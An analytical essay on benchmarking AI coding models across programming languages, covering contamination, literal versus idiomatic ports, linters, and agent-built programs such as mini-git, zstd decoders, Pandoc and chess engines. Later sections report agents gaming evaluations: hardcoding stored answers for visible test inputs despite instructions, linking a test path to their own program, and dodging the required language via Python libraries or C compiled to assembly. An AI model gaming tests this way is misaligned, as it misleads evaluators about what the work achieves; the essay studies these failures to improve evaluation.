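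Training also changed the kinds of bugs. The team had Sonnet 4 label the bugs in OCaml programs for 100 problems, allowing several labels per program. After training, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with flaws in the algorithm rose from 18% to 25%, probably because these flaws are easier to see in a program that otherwise works. The labels are a model's judgments, but they suggest that much of the original failure in OCaml came from difficulty with the language itself.

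### Release dates and contamination

LiveCodeBench records when each problem first appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than a model's training data. This works especially well for comparing languages, because a new contest problem has no published solution in any of them.

The filter depends on knowing when each model's training data ended. Ivanova and colleagues give October 2024 for most of the Qwen3 models and November 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, both before February 2025. They give no date for several models. For GPT-OSS, they list the day OpenAI released the models, 5 August 2025, which is after the test problems appeared. The training data must have ended earlier, but the listed date doesn't establish that the problems weren't in that data. The newest problems in this comparison are from May 2025, so testing a model trained in 2026 requires newer ones.

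Ivanova and colleagues list "language-specific contamination" among their main findings, meaning that the evidence of leaked problems varies by programming language, but their analysis doesn't establish this. They show that scores drop on problems newer than a model's training data. This is reasonable evidence of some contamination, but the chart averages all twelve languages. In the appendix, where they chart each language separately, they call the decline universal and say it suggests the causes aren't language-specific. They also acknowledge that newer problems may simply be harder.

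Their published scores allow a rough comparison by language. The table shows the average scores of seven Qwen3 reasoning models on all 1,055 problems and on the recent ones alone.

| Language | All problems | February to May 2025 | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 76.4% | 58.5% | 18.0 | 23% |
| C++ | 71.3% | 56.2% | 15.0 | 21% |
| Rust | 50.9% | 38.7% | 12.2 | 24% |
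| Go | 50.0% | 41.0% | 9.0 | 18% |
| Kotlin | 51.0% | 45.7% | 5.3 | 10% |

Python and Rust lose about the same share of their scores, though Python loses 1.5 times as many points. The larger loss in points might suggest that the models had memorised more Python solutions, but the gap depends on the scale used, so these figures don't show that contamination favours Python over Rust.

Kotlin stands out on either scale, perhaps because the models had seen few Kotlin solutions to the older problems. The older problems may also have had input that was awkward to read in Kotlin, which would lower the score on the full set and make the fall look smaller.

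A better test would use two models whose training data ended at different times. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-Coder's data ended in March 2024 and Qwen3's in October 2024. Problems from the months between are new to the older model but may be familiar to the newer one. In each language, researchers could measure how much larger the newer model's advantage is on those problems than on problems new to both. Comparing the models on the same problems would remove most of the effect of rising difficulty. If the extra advantage were clearly larger in Python than in Rust, that would be evidence that contamination differs by language.

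## When a port does not look like real code in the language

Contest problems are easy to pose in twelve languages because problem setters avoid anything that depends on a particular language. Ivanova and colleagues note that setters do this because LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces support many languages. As a result, no problem requires the distinctive features of Go or Rust. A model could get full marks in Go and still be unable to do much of what Go programmers do at work.

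Expressing a known algorithm in Go is only part of programming in Go. Programmers also need to choose suitable types, know the usual tools and write idiomatic code, which is code written the way experienced users of the language normally write it. A problem that has to make sense in every language can only require what they all offer, mainly numbers, text, lists and loops, so it tests algorithms and syntax much more than these other skills.

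### What a port keeps and what it leaves out

One MBPP exercise asks for the second smallest number in a list. Cassano and colleagues give it this signature in TypeScript:

```typescript
function second_smallest(numbers: (number | number)[]): number | undefined
```

A TypeScript programmer would normally call the function `secondSmallest` and give the argument the type `number[]`. The redundant union in `(number | number)[]` probably comes from Python, which has separate types for whole and decimal numbers, while TypeScript uses `number` for both. An earlier version lacked the parentheses, and TypeScript reads `number | number[]` as "a number or an array of numbers" instead of just an array.

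The function also returns either a number or `undefined`, much as a Python function might return a number or `None`. This is normal in TypeScript, but a Go programmer would more often return two values, the number and a boolean for whether there is an answer.

The features that a port never needs probably matter more than its names and types.

| Language | Feature | What programmers use it for |
|---|---|---|
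| Rust | Ownership and borrowing | Controlling which part of a program may use or free a piece of memory |
| Go | Goroutines | Running many tasks at once, such as one per network connection |
| C++ | Templates | Writing code once for many types of data |
| Haskell | Type design | Defining types so that the compiler rejects invalid data |

A HumanEval problem passes a few values to a function and checks the result, so the solution doesn't need concurrency, and the signature already gives the types. Rust's ownership rules still apply, but the difficult ones rarely matter in a function that receives its own copy of each argument and returns a new value.

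HumanEval covers Python's own features unevenly. When Cassano and colleagues grouped its problems by the types in their signatures, only three used dictionaries, one of Python's most common data structures. The type of problem had no significant overall effect on Codex's scores. Codex did seem to do badly on problems with tuples in many languages, including Java, which has no built-in tuple. But it did well on them in JavaScript, which doesn't have one either, so a missing data type doesn't necessarily lower the score.

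### One problem with two interfaces

Suppose a Python function finds the longest word in a text where spaces and commas separate the words. It returns None if there are no words, and no test contains a tie. Here are two ways to pose the problem in Rust.

```rust
// Literal port of the Python function
fn longest_word(text: String) -> Option<String>

// Interface that a Rust programmer would be more likely to choose
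fn longest_word(text: &str) -> Option<&str>
```

In the literal port, the function takes over the text and returns a new string. In the native version, the `&` means the function only borrows the text. It returns a reference to the part that contains the word, without copying anything. Now suppose a model starts both versions by replacing the commas with spaces.

```rust
let spaced = text.replace(',', " ");
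let longest = spaced.split_whitespace().max_by_key(|w| w.chars().count());
```

To pass the literal port, the model only has to copy the word into a new string. In the native version, it would return `longest` directly, and the compiler would reject the program because `longest` refers to part of `spaced`, which Rust deletes when the function ends. A correct native solution splits the original text at both characters. A model that has learned to copy everything would pass the literal port but fail the native version, even though it can implement the algorithm.

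Conversely, a model that writes normal Kotlin could fail because of the overly general types that Titov and colleagues found in the old Kotlin version of HumanEval.

However, the native interface rules out a shortcut that the Python version allows, so a lower score in Rust would come partly from a stricter task. Multi-LCB avoids the choice of interface by using programs that read and print text. The model can organise such a program however it likes, but the harness never checks whether it is organised well.

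### How much the style of a port matters

In the MultiPL-E experiments, Codex's scores changed by up to 8 points when the prompt changed but the problem did not. None of these experiments measured the effect of the most visible oddity in many ports, function names written in Python's style instead of the target language's. Newer models may also be less sensitive to such details than Codex was.

*SACTOR* (2025), a system for translating C into Rust, provides some evidence of how well more recent models write idiomatic code. It has a model first produce a working but unidiomatic Rust program, then rewrite it idiomatically. On one set of C programs, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 94% in the first step and 93% in the second. GPT-4o fell from 83% to 78%, and Llama 3.3 fell from 68% to 50%, losing about a quarter of its working programs.

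These drops don't quite measure the effect of asking for idiomatic code, because the second step starts from the output of the first. That means the success rate can hardly rise, and the model already has a working Rust program to copy from. A model that writes idiomatic Rust from the start might do better or worse.

A better-controlled experiment would give the same models a literal and an idiomatic port of each problem, with tests for the same behaviour. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) uses this design to study code cleanliness, pairing repositories that behave identically but differ in how many rule violations the code analyser SonarQube finds. For ports, the two Kotlin versions of HumanEval would be a convenient place to start, but the new version also has corrected tests, so the old version's tests would need the same corrections first.

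### Measuring idiomatic code

The usual score, pass@1, ignores style. In the forum thread *A new LLM benchmark for Julia programming*, a participant complains that models often write correct but "un-Julian" code, and that it gets the same credit as idiomatic code. Researchers have tried to measure how idiomatic code is with automatic checks and expert-written criteria.

#### Linters

A linter checks code against a list of rules without running it. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, ran linters and similar tools on solutions to 721 LeetCode problems in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. The first three are functional languages, in which programmers prefer to build new values instead of changing existing ones. A program counted as clean if the tools found no violations. The last column below multiplies the first two, and each cell gives GPT-4o's result and then GPT-5's.

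| Language | Passed the tests | Clean, among those that passed | Passed and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 27% → 42% | 46% → 45% | 13% → 19% |
| OCaml | 36% → 52% | 61% → 44% | 22% → 23% |
| Scala | 39% → 58% | 77% → 57% | 30% → 33% |
| Java | 44% → 61% | 63% → 51% | 28% → 31% |

Lang and colleagues think GPT-5 may sacrifice style to pass more tests. A simpler explanation is that the extra problems GPT-5 solved were probably harder and needed longer programs, which have more places to break a style rule. In every language, GPT-5 wrote at least as many programs that were both correct and clean as the other model did. Comparing the two models only on problems that both solved would show whether GPT-5's style got worse.

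Newer evidence also points away from a general decline. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. Lang and colleagues had also turned off GPT-5's reasoning, which may have affected its coding style.

The figures can't be used to rank the languages, because each language has its own tools and rules. In OCaml, most violations involved layout, such as unnecessary parentheses. When Lang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to correct its OCaml programs, with only a general reminder about functional style, the share of clean programs rose from 44% to 87%, and the number of correct programs rose too. GPT-5 could evidently write OCaml that satisfied the tools. In Scala, the most common violation was the keyword `return`, which Scala programmers usually leave out. That is better evidence of a pattern carried over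 from Java, and the same request raised GPT-5's share of clean Scala programs only from 57% to 62%.

Lang and colleagues also searched the programs for signs of imperative style, in which code works by changing stored values step by step. They found them in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs, 88% of its Haskell programs and 80% of its OCaml programs. The Haskell figure is doubtful because the search counted `let` bindings, which are common in good Haskell. The tasks may also have encouraged this style. A program converted the Haskell and OCaml starter code from Python and turned a Python grid into a Haskell list of lists. Reaching the thousandth item of a Haskell list means stepping through every item before it, so a Haskell programmer might well have chosen an array.

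*Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) tested open models in twelve languages but had no usable linters for Ruby, C#, Scala, PHP or Swift. Stable-Code-Instruct-3B got the best score for code structure even though it solved the fewest problems, because a very simple program can be tidy and still wrong. The largest group of linter warnings, about a quarter, concerned print statements. If a task requires the program to print its answer, the task itself causes the warning.

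Linter scores are also easy to improve without improving the code. In Kadam's experiments, feeding an analyser's warnings back to the models reduced the number of warnings, but a judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

#### Criteria written by experts

For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and decided what they would require before accepting a change. One C++ task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning in the program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so a test that compared only the output would accept this solution. It fails the maintainers' criteria because the lines would end up in different places if someone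 later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks. A solution that breaks any essential requirement gets zero. The score combines correctness, style and other qualities, so it doesn't measure idiom alone. A language model applies the maintainers' style criteria, and its mistakes could vary by language. The tasks also differ between projects, so the results can't be used to compare languages. Cognition has since released version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

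#### Checking whether a feature does its job

A harness can measure the effects of some language features. In *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, Cheng, Ringoot and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary versions of twelve algorithms in C++, Python and Julia and asked them to spread the work over several processor cores. Each language needed its own tools for the same problem. Python used separate processes, C++ used threads, and Julia used a specialised library called Polyester.

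On the five sorting algorithms, GPT 5.4 wrote correct programs in all three languages after one prompt. None of the fifteen ran faster than the original on lists of 10,000 numbers, so none achieved the purpose of the exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a faster program in seven of the fifteen cases, three in Julia and two in each of the other languages. The two models would have scored the same on correctness alone. The differences between languages are too small to interpret, but the method works for a fixed problem and doesn't require anyone to judge style.

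### Tasks written for each language

The opposite approach is to write separate tasks for each language. For *McEval*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) had ten software developers write about 50 problems in each of 40 languages, with solutions and tests. They objected that translating Python problems reduces the variety of the data. The languages include AWK, which is used to process text files, and HTML and JSON, which are formats for documents and data. Few of HumanEval's problems would make sense in those.

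Separate problems don't necessarily exercise what is special about a language, though. Under the guidelines in the paper's main text, each problem needs a clear description, a solution, tests and a difficulty rating, but it doesn't have to use the language's own features. Each of the 50 problems is worth two points, and no problem in one language has a counterpart in another. Ivanova and colleagues criticise McEval for this reason.

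*AutoCodeBench* has 3,920 problems, divided almost evenly between 20 languages. For Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell, a model turned real GitHub code in that language into a self-contained program, which was then run to produce tests. The model wrote the problem description last. For the other fourteen languages, the team translated problems from a better-supported language, such as Python into Elixir and C++ into Rust. The translated problems were ones left over from the original sets, so the Elixir problems have the drawbacks of ports without matching Python problems to compare them with.

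Comparisons across such sets can be misleading. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 38.7% of the Rust ones, a gap of about 42 points. On AutoCodeBench-Lite, a selection of harder problems that models had solved at least twice, that gap disappeared, and it scored 65.6% in Elixir and 67.5% in Rust.

Part of the reason is how the team filtered out easy problems. They dropped any problem that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved in all ten attempts, but they suspect that this model is too weak in less common languages for the filter to remove the easy problems there. Aider's rule similarly kept different exercises in each language. Unsolvable problems may be another reason. Together, the tested models solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems but only 61.3% of the Rust ones and 52.8% of the PHP ones. The unsolved problems could be very hard or faulty.

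### Combining shared and native tasks

Native tasks are most useful when someone wants a model for work in one language. An iPhone developer, for example, has little use for translated Python puzzles. The 28 Swift problems by Petrukha and colleagues include running other programs, comparing version numbers and building a cache of limited size. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored similarly on HumanEval in Python, with 90.3% and 88.4%, but on the Swift problems GPT-4o scored 88.9% and the Qwen model only 40.0%. Across all the models, 86% of the failed Swift programs didn't compile.

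But Qwen's drop of 48 points combines a change of language with a change of tasks. Scores on a well-checked Swift port of HumanEval would separate the two effects. If Qwen scored about 85% on the port, most of the drop would come from the new tasks and the Swift features they require. If it scored 45%, Qwen would be failing many simple functions in Swift. Without scores on shared problems, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

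This is the main argument for a mixed design, in which every language gets the same core problems and a smaller set of its own. Go's set might include a problem that requires stopping a group of goroutines cleanly, and Haskell's might include one in which the model designs the types itself. Researchers can use the core scores to compare languages and the language-specific scores to compare models within a language. The two scores should stay separate, because averaging them would bring back the problem of unequal tasks.

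The core can also include some native skills. Several languages can run tasks in parallel, so a benchmark can require a speed-up in each of them, as Cheng and colleagues did. Interfaces can also follow each language's habits while the required behaviour stays the same. *CodeGeeX* took a step towards this by rewriting HumanEval by hand to suit each language's programming style. Keeping the literal port as well for a sample of problems would be useful, because the difference between the two scores would show how much of a model's apparent weakness in a language comes from the style of the port.

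## Having agents build the same program in many languages

Even someone who ports a problem carefully makes decisions that a programmer would normally make, such as which types a function takes and returns. An evaluator can leave those decisions to the agent by asking for a whole program. The agent gets a specification, an otherwise empty directory and the name of a language. It chooses the files, types and functions, runs its own code, and stops when it thinks the program is finished. The harness then runs the program and checks its behavior with black-box tests, as in Multi-LCB.

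Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation group METR, is a strict version of this design. Agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code or using the internet, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. The public part has 22 programs, each posed in six languages, for a total of 132 tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program passed all but one of 2,001 tests.

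Runs like this are too expensive to repeat freely. One of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard therefore uses only 15 of the programs, each in two languages, usually Go and Ada.

The original programs are open source, so a model may have memorised them. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of having been memorised and failed on some that did. But gotree is written in Go, so having memorised its code would probably help a model more in Go than in Ada.

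### The mini-git experiment

*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, 2026) describes a much cheaper experiment from March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to write a small imitation of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The first phase covered four commands, which create a repository, add files, save a version and list past versions. The second phase added four more, including commands to compare versions and restore an old one. The agent's instructions were to read the specification, implement it and make sure a test script passed.

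Endoh tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 languages, plus versions of Python and Ruby whose code also had to pass a strict type checker (mypy for Python and Steep for Ruby). Each language or type-checked version had 20 trials of each phase, for 600 runs in total. The costs and total times below are averages for both phases combined.

| Language | Cost | Total time | First phase | Second phase | Lines of code |
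|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73 s | 33 s | 40 s | 219 |
| Python | $0.38 | 75 s | 33 s | 42 s | 235 |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 81 s | 36 s | 45 s | 248 |
| Go | $0.50 | 102 s | 48 s | 54 s | 324 |
| Rust | $0.54 | 114 s | 54 s | 60 s | 303 |
| Perl | $0.55 | 130 s | 84 s | 46 s | 315 |
| Python with mypy | $0.57 | 125 s | 53 s | 73 s | 326 |
| Lua | $0.58 | 144 s | 96 s | 47 s | 398 |
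| TypeScript | $0.62 | 133 s | 70 s | 63 s | 310 |
| C | $0.74 | 156 s | 65 s | 91 s | 517 |
| Haskell | $0.74 | 174 s | 74 s | 100 s | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | $0.84 | 187 s | 105 s | 82 s | 304 |

Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers about that bias, concluded that the agent took 1.4 to 2.6 times as much time and money with statically typed languages. The technology press repeated this conclusion, for example in InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark*. But Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamic languages, and each cost more than Go, Java or Rust. The table shows an advantage for three very widely used scripting languages, and that advantage may have more to do with how much of their code was in the model's training data than with their type systems.

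The type checkers provide a better comparison because the language stays the same. Adding mypy raised the cost of the Python programs by half, and Steep more than doubled the cost of the Ruby ones. In the first phase, the agent needed an average of 20 rounds of tool use with Steep and 6 without it. Endoh suggests that the model may be less proficient with Steep than with mypy. The experiment was also unlikely to show any benefit from type checking, since nearly every program passed the tests anyway.

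Most of the difference between Perl or Lua and the leading three arose in the first phase. In the second phase, Perl and Lua were almost as fast as JavaScript. Endoh notes that some languages need configuration files at the start of a project, but a short Perl or Lua script normally doesn't. Another possible cause is the hash function, which turns a file's contents into a short identifier. The specification used a custom hash function instead of Git's so that no language would need a library. Hash functions usually rely on fixed-size integers, which are awkward to imitate in some languages. A reader of the post gave this as the reason Elixir did badly in two informal trials. If Lua and Perl had the same problem, the custom function put them at a disadvantage, even though it was meant to remove a difference between languages.

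### What the test script got wrong

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh noted that both languages have unusual concepts (Rust's ownership rules and Haskell's monads) but said this could be a coincidence. Still, the failures seemed to support the idea that agents struggle with difficult languages.

The Rust failures came from the test script. One test looked for the agent's program one directory too high, at a path where no file existed. The agent in the first Go run worked around this by creating a link from that path to its own program. After that, the test ran the Go program, whatever language the script was supposed to be testing. The failed Rust runs happened before the link existed. In August 2026 a software engineer rescored the Rust programs using their own executables, and all passed.

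In one of the failed runs, the agent said the tests were wrong. Endoh took this for a hallucination because the other Rust runs passed. The agent appears to have been right, and the later runs passed that test because it was running a Go program instead of theirs.

This leaves one failure, in Haskell, which isn't enough to draw conclusions about difficult languages. The near-perfect results of the other languages are also uncertain, because a program that would have failed the misdirected test could pass it because of the Go program. Two other tests passed regardless of the value they were meant to check, including one meant to confirm that a new version records which version came before it.

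The cost figures are more reliable, since they don't depend on whether the script scored a program correctly. But they measure the cost of passing a limited set of tests that the agent could read, and many of the programs left out large parts of the specification. If the Ruby programs omitted more than the C programs, some of the $0.38 difference in cost comes from unfinished work. Running every program against a fuller, hidden set of tests would show whether the programs in the cheaper languages were as complete as the others.

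The task is also small. InfoQ reports an objection, raised on the programming forum Lobsters, that few useful prototypes are only 200 lines long. At that size, a few extra rounds spent on configuration or a compiler error can make up a large share of the bill.

Giving each run its own container would have prevented the accident with the link. Every run in all 15 conditions would also have failed the misdirected test until someone fixed the test, which would have made the failure hard to mistake for a weakness in Rust.

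### Two larger tasks

The same engineer had agents build two larger programs, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex (not the early model of that name) with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked at medium effort or at "ultra", the highest setting, which lets an agent do much more work on a task.

In the first task, agents had to write a complete decoder for zstd, a compression format, from its published specification, without internet access or sight of the tests. At medium effort, the common dynamic languages tended to score higher and cost less than the static ones, much as in the mini-git results, although the best static languages were close behind. At ultra effort, however, a couple of static languages did best, and static languages outnumbered dynamic ones among the better results. A team that tested only at medium effort could easily have reported a general advantage for dynamic languages.

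Programs in more popular languages tended to cost less to produce and to be correct more often, but the relationship was weak to moderate. Assembly and the more obscure languages, including J, did poorly. J is very compact and had looked extremely economical in an earlier comparison based on trivial problems, but short programs save money only if the agent can write them without many failed attempts.

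Clojure's poor result came from a single mistake. Most of the agents created bytes with a Clojure function that raises an error for values from 128 to 255, which are half of the values a byte can hold. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders failed tests because of this, compared with 5 of 40 at ultra effort. The mistake shows a gap in the model's knowledge of Clojure that would matter in any program that handles raw bytes, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the model writes Clojure programs that handle text.

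Clojure did much better on the second task, which involved text. Agents had to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The task came from ProgramBench, which gives an agent a program's documentation and lets it run the program, but hides the tests. That can be unfair, because the tests may cover features the agent has no reasonable way to discover. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes two commands in a biology program that the tests use but the documentation never mentions. In the modified Pandoc task, agents could use ProgramBench's tests while working, but were scored on a separate, held-out set.

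The held-out tests were essential. In early trials, several agents passed every visible test with brittle code, some of which checked for particular test inputs and printed stored answers. Telling agents not to cheat didn't stop this. Telling them that hidden tests would decide their score lowered their results on the visible tests but substantially raised them on the hidden ones. The mini-git agents had only visible tests, so they didn't have this reason to write more general code.

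Neither dynamic nor static languages had a clear advantage on Pandoc. Obscure languages again tended to do badly, and assembly did worse than it had on zstd. The scores did not reflect differences in memory safety. A quick inspection found memory errors, such as reading past the end of a table in a damaged file, in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. Rust's compiler prevents most errors of that kind. Fixing the C and C++ programs would have made them much more expensive than the Rust ones, so the original costs make C and C++ look better than they should.

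Two tasks are enough to refute a claim that dynamic languages are always cheaper, but not to rank individual languages. Clojure's change in position between the tasks shows how much a result can depend on a single function. A third task, implementing a board game from ambiguous rules, did not distinguish between the languages because agents scored about zero in all of them.

Preparing the zstd task also showed how easily a multi-language harness goes wrong. Agents had helped set it up, and the engineer had to have more than 100 faults corrected, counting a fault once for each language it affected. The Rust environment lacked the usual formatting and checking tools, Haskell agents had instructions to avoid a standard library for handling bytes, and the Zig compiler was several versions old. Any of these could have looked like a weakness of the model in the results. One very hard test had to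 be removed because the official zstd program failed it too. The specification was ambiguous on the point it tested, and agents working in some languages happened to choose the expected reading more often than agents working in others.

### Chess engines in 17 languages

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, tested a much wider range of languages. They had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess engines, which are programs that choose moves. For the main comparison, the agents built 29 engines from scratch in 17 languages, ranging from Java and Rust to COBOL, SQL, the typesetting system LaTeX, and Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands. The other five were special cases, including two translations of an existing engine.

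Chess suits this design because its rules are the same in every language and most engines communicate through a standard text protocol. A test called perft counts all the positions that can arise within a given number of moves. The correct counts are public, so a wrong count reveals an error in how an engine implements the rules. Games against other engines measure how well it plays.

Acher supervised the sessions under fixed rules that allowed installing missing tools, pasting error messages and asking for a stronger engine, but not suggesting an algorithm. A later check of 374 follow-up prompts found no violations. The sessions had no fixed budget, however, and each ended when the engine's progress stalled.

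The agents built at least one working chess engine in every language, though some engines relied partly on other languages. For several languages, including APL and Lean, Acher and Jézéquel could find no earlier open-source engine of similar scope. The agents are therefore unlikely to have copied their engines in those languages, although they could still draw on published descriptions of chess algorithms.

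The programs varied widely in strength and cost. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead should score about 75%. They come from games under the same time control, mostly against the same five reference engines. To compare costs between the two companies' agents, Acher and Jézéquel applied one price per token to both, so the dollar figures aren't the amounts actually billed.

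| Language | Agent | Elo rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 2096 | $1.96 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 1989 | $103.19 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1753 | $48.44 |
| Python | Codex | 1616 | $40.45 |
| Java | Codex | 1509 | $30.53 |
| C | Codex | 1402 | $22.25 |
| COBOL | Codex | 1365 | $473.50 |
| Ruby | Codex | 1346 | $86.34 |
| Brainfuck | Codex | 1299 | $234.60 |
| COBOL | Claude Code | 1274 | $181.62 |
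| APL | Codex | 686 | $155.52 |

Engines in mainstream languages typically cost about $40, while those in COBOL and Brainfuck cost roughly $60 to $480. Acher and Jézéquel found that cost depended more on how many times an agent repeated the cycle of testing and repair than on the language alone.

The $1.96 cost listed for the best Java engine is hard to believe. The log records about 14,000 output tokens for 4,884 lines of code, and fewer than three tokens per line is too few to write ordinary Java. Part of the session is probably missing from the log, as it is for several other Claude Code engines whose costs the paper leaves blank.

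### Why playing strength is hard to interpret

A chess engine looks ahead by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. With a fixed amount of time per game, a faster program examines more positions and usually chooses better moves. An agent could write the same algorithm equally well in two languages and still get a much weaker engine in the slower language.

The translated engines come closest to showing the size of this effect. Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version scored 1922 and the COBOL version 1404, so the Rust version should take about 95% of the points in a match between them. Both have the same design, so most of the gap probably comes from speed, although Codex may also have made more mistakes in COBOL.

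An engine's playing strength depended on much more than speed. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second, compared with about 42,000 in Python and 20,000 in Ruby. Yet the better Ruby engine was rated 1753 and the two C engines only 1440 and 1402, so the C agents had evidently wasted much of their language's speed advantage.

One reason was poor feedback: most agents estimated their engines' strength from a few quick games, usually 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agent that wrote the assembly engine estimated its rating at 2481, but the measured rating was 1403. An agent that relies on such an estimate may stop early or keep changes that don't help. When Acher and Jézéquel restarted one C session with better-calibrated opponents, the engine's rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. This was a single run, but the language and model were the same, and the gain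 was larger than most of the differences between mainstream languages.

Limiting every engine to the same number of positions per move, instead of the same time, would remove most of the effect of speed. The remaining differences would reflect how well each engine searches and judges positions. The timed ratings are still useful to someone who wants a strong engine, since the language's speed will affect how well it plays. But they can't show whether a model is better at programming in Rust than in COBOL.

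Acher and Jézéquel don't claim that they can. They list six factors that their study can't separate from the language:

- How well the model knows the language. This is language competence, and only part of the difference in ratings.
- Chance within a session. The two Java engines are 587 points apart, and most languages had only one or two sessions.
- The platform, meaning the compiler, its settings, the operating system and the processor.
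- The budget, which ranged from about $1.50 to $474 per engine.
- The way the agent measured its own progress, as in the restarted C session.
- The features each engine has. Engines in mainstream languages more often include advanced search methods, so the effect of the language is mixed with the effect of those methods.

A follow-up experiment could hold the budget and the reference opponents fixed and repeat each session many times. Some other factors partly result from the language. A slow engine plays fewer test games per hour, which gives its agent less information, and an advanced search method may not be worth adding to a program that can barely search two moves ahead. Forcing every engine to have the same features would help isolate the model's competence, but it would also hide some of the language's practical effects.

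### When agents avoid the required language

An agent can pass the tests without doing the work in the assigned language. When Acher and Jézéquel asked Codex for a chess engine in CSS, the language for styling web pages, its early drafts imported a Python chess library. Python applied the rules and generated the moves, and CSS only drew the board.

The case of Rust is less clear. Codex used a Rust package for the board and the legal moves, then wrote the search and the evaluation of positions itself. A Rust programmer might well do the same, and the finished program is in Rust. But an agent working in COBOL would have to write those parts too, because there is probably no such package. Comparing the two engines would then partly compare each language's libraries.

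The zstd task had the same problem in assembly. In the first version, agents wrote the decoder in C and compiled it to assembly. Their results were roughly as good as in other languages, which made assembly look no harder than C. After the engineer banned this approach, results in assembly fell well behind those in other languages.

Writing a program that generates the required code is harder to classify. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, and looking up one square of a chessboard takes about 20,000 characters. Claude Code wrote a Python program of about 7,400 lines that generated 5.6 MB of Brainfuck. All the chess decisions happened in Brainfuck, and when the user asked whether some of the logic could move to Python, the agent argued against it. Codex's Brainfuck engine, the one in the table, kept part of its logic in Python, so its rating of 1299 shouldn't count as a result for Brainfuck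 alone. The pure Brainfuck engine took more than 30 seconds per move and lost its games on time.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) measured how much agents can raise their scores by writing programs that generate their solutions. Six agents attempted the same 80 short problems in each of four deliberately odd languages, including Brainfuck and Befunge-98, in which a program is laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. Models do almost perfectly on these problems in Python, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the language. The strongest agents started writing generators unprompted. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of hand-written code, which failed. It then wrote a generator in Python, and the 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck this produced passed.

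The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the two strongest agents solved under different rules.

| How the agent had to write Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

GPT-5.4 seems to have mastered Brainfuck when it uses a generator, but it fails most of the problems without one. To write the generator, the agent still has to know which Brainfuck commands will produce each effect. But it can keep track of memory with ordinary named variables in Python, which avoids much of what makes Brainfuck hard.

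Weaker agents had trouble building the generator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and the same number after reading a description of the strategy. With a library of helper code for building generators, it solved 64, so its original score was a poor predictor of what it could do with better tools.

Sharma and colleagues enforced direct writing by removing the agents' command-line access, telling them to write the language themselves, and rejecting any submission whose workspace contained a generator. Losing the command line may also have made it harder to test programs on many inputs, so part of the fall from 79 to 29 could come from weaker testing. A cleaner experiment would let agents run test scripts but block scripts that write code in the required language.

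#### How to detect it

Acher and Jézéquel read the changes to the engines' core code, searched for imported chess libraries, checked that the tests were independent of the engine, and corrected the agent when they caught it avoiding the language it was meant to use. They also compared the code with distinctive features of well-known engines and searched the session logs for signs of copying. They classed 27 of the 29 main engines as written from scratch. The exceptions were the CSS engine and the Rust engine that used a package.

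Correcting the agent during a session makes sense when the aim is a working engine, but in a comparison of languages it gives extra human help to the languages agents tend to avoid most. Recording the violation and starting a new run with a clearer instruction treats the languages more equally.

Searching for known libraries also misses anything the reviewer didn't think to look for. A stronger check is to copy only the permitted source files into a clean container, build them there and run the tests. The container should have only the required language's tools and approved libraries, with no internet access. This would remove the Python library behind the CSS engine, the link in the mini-git experiment and, unless the rules allowed it, the Rust package.

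Testing the finished program in a clean container won't reveal whether the agent generated it using another language, because the file is still in the required language. The agent's logs and workspace contain the evidence, such as a Python script that writes a Brainfuck file or a command that compiles C to assembly. Removing other compilers from the agent's environment prevents some of this, though the harness may need Python.

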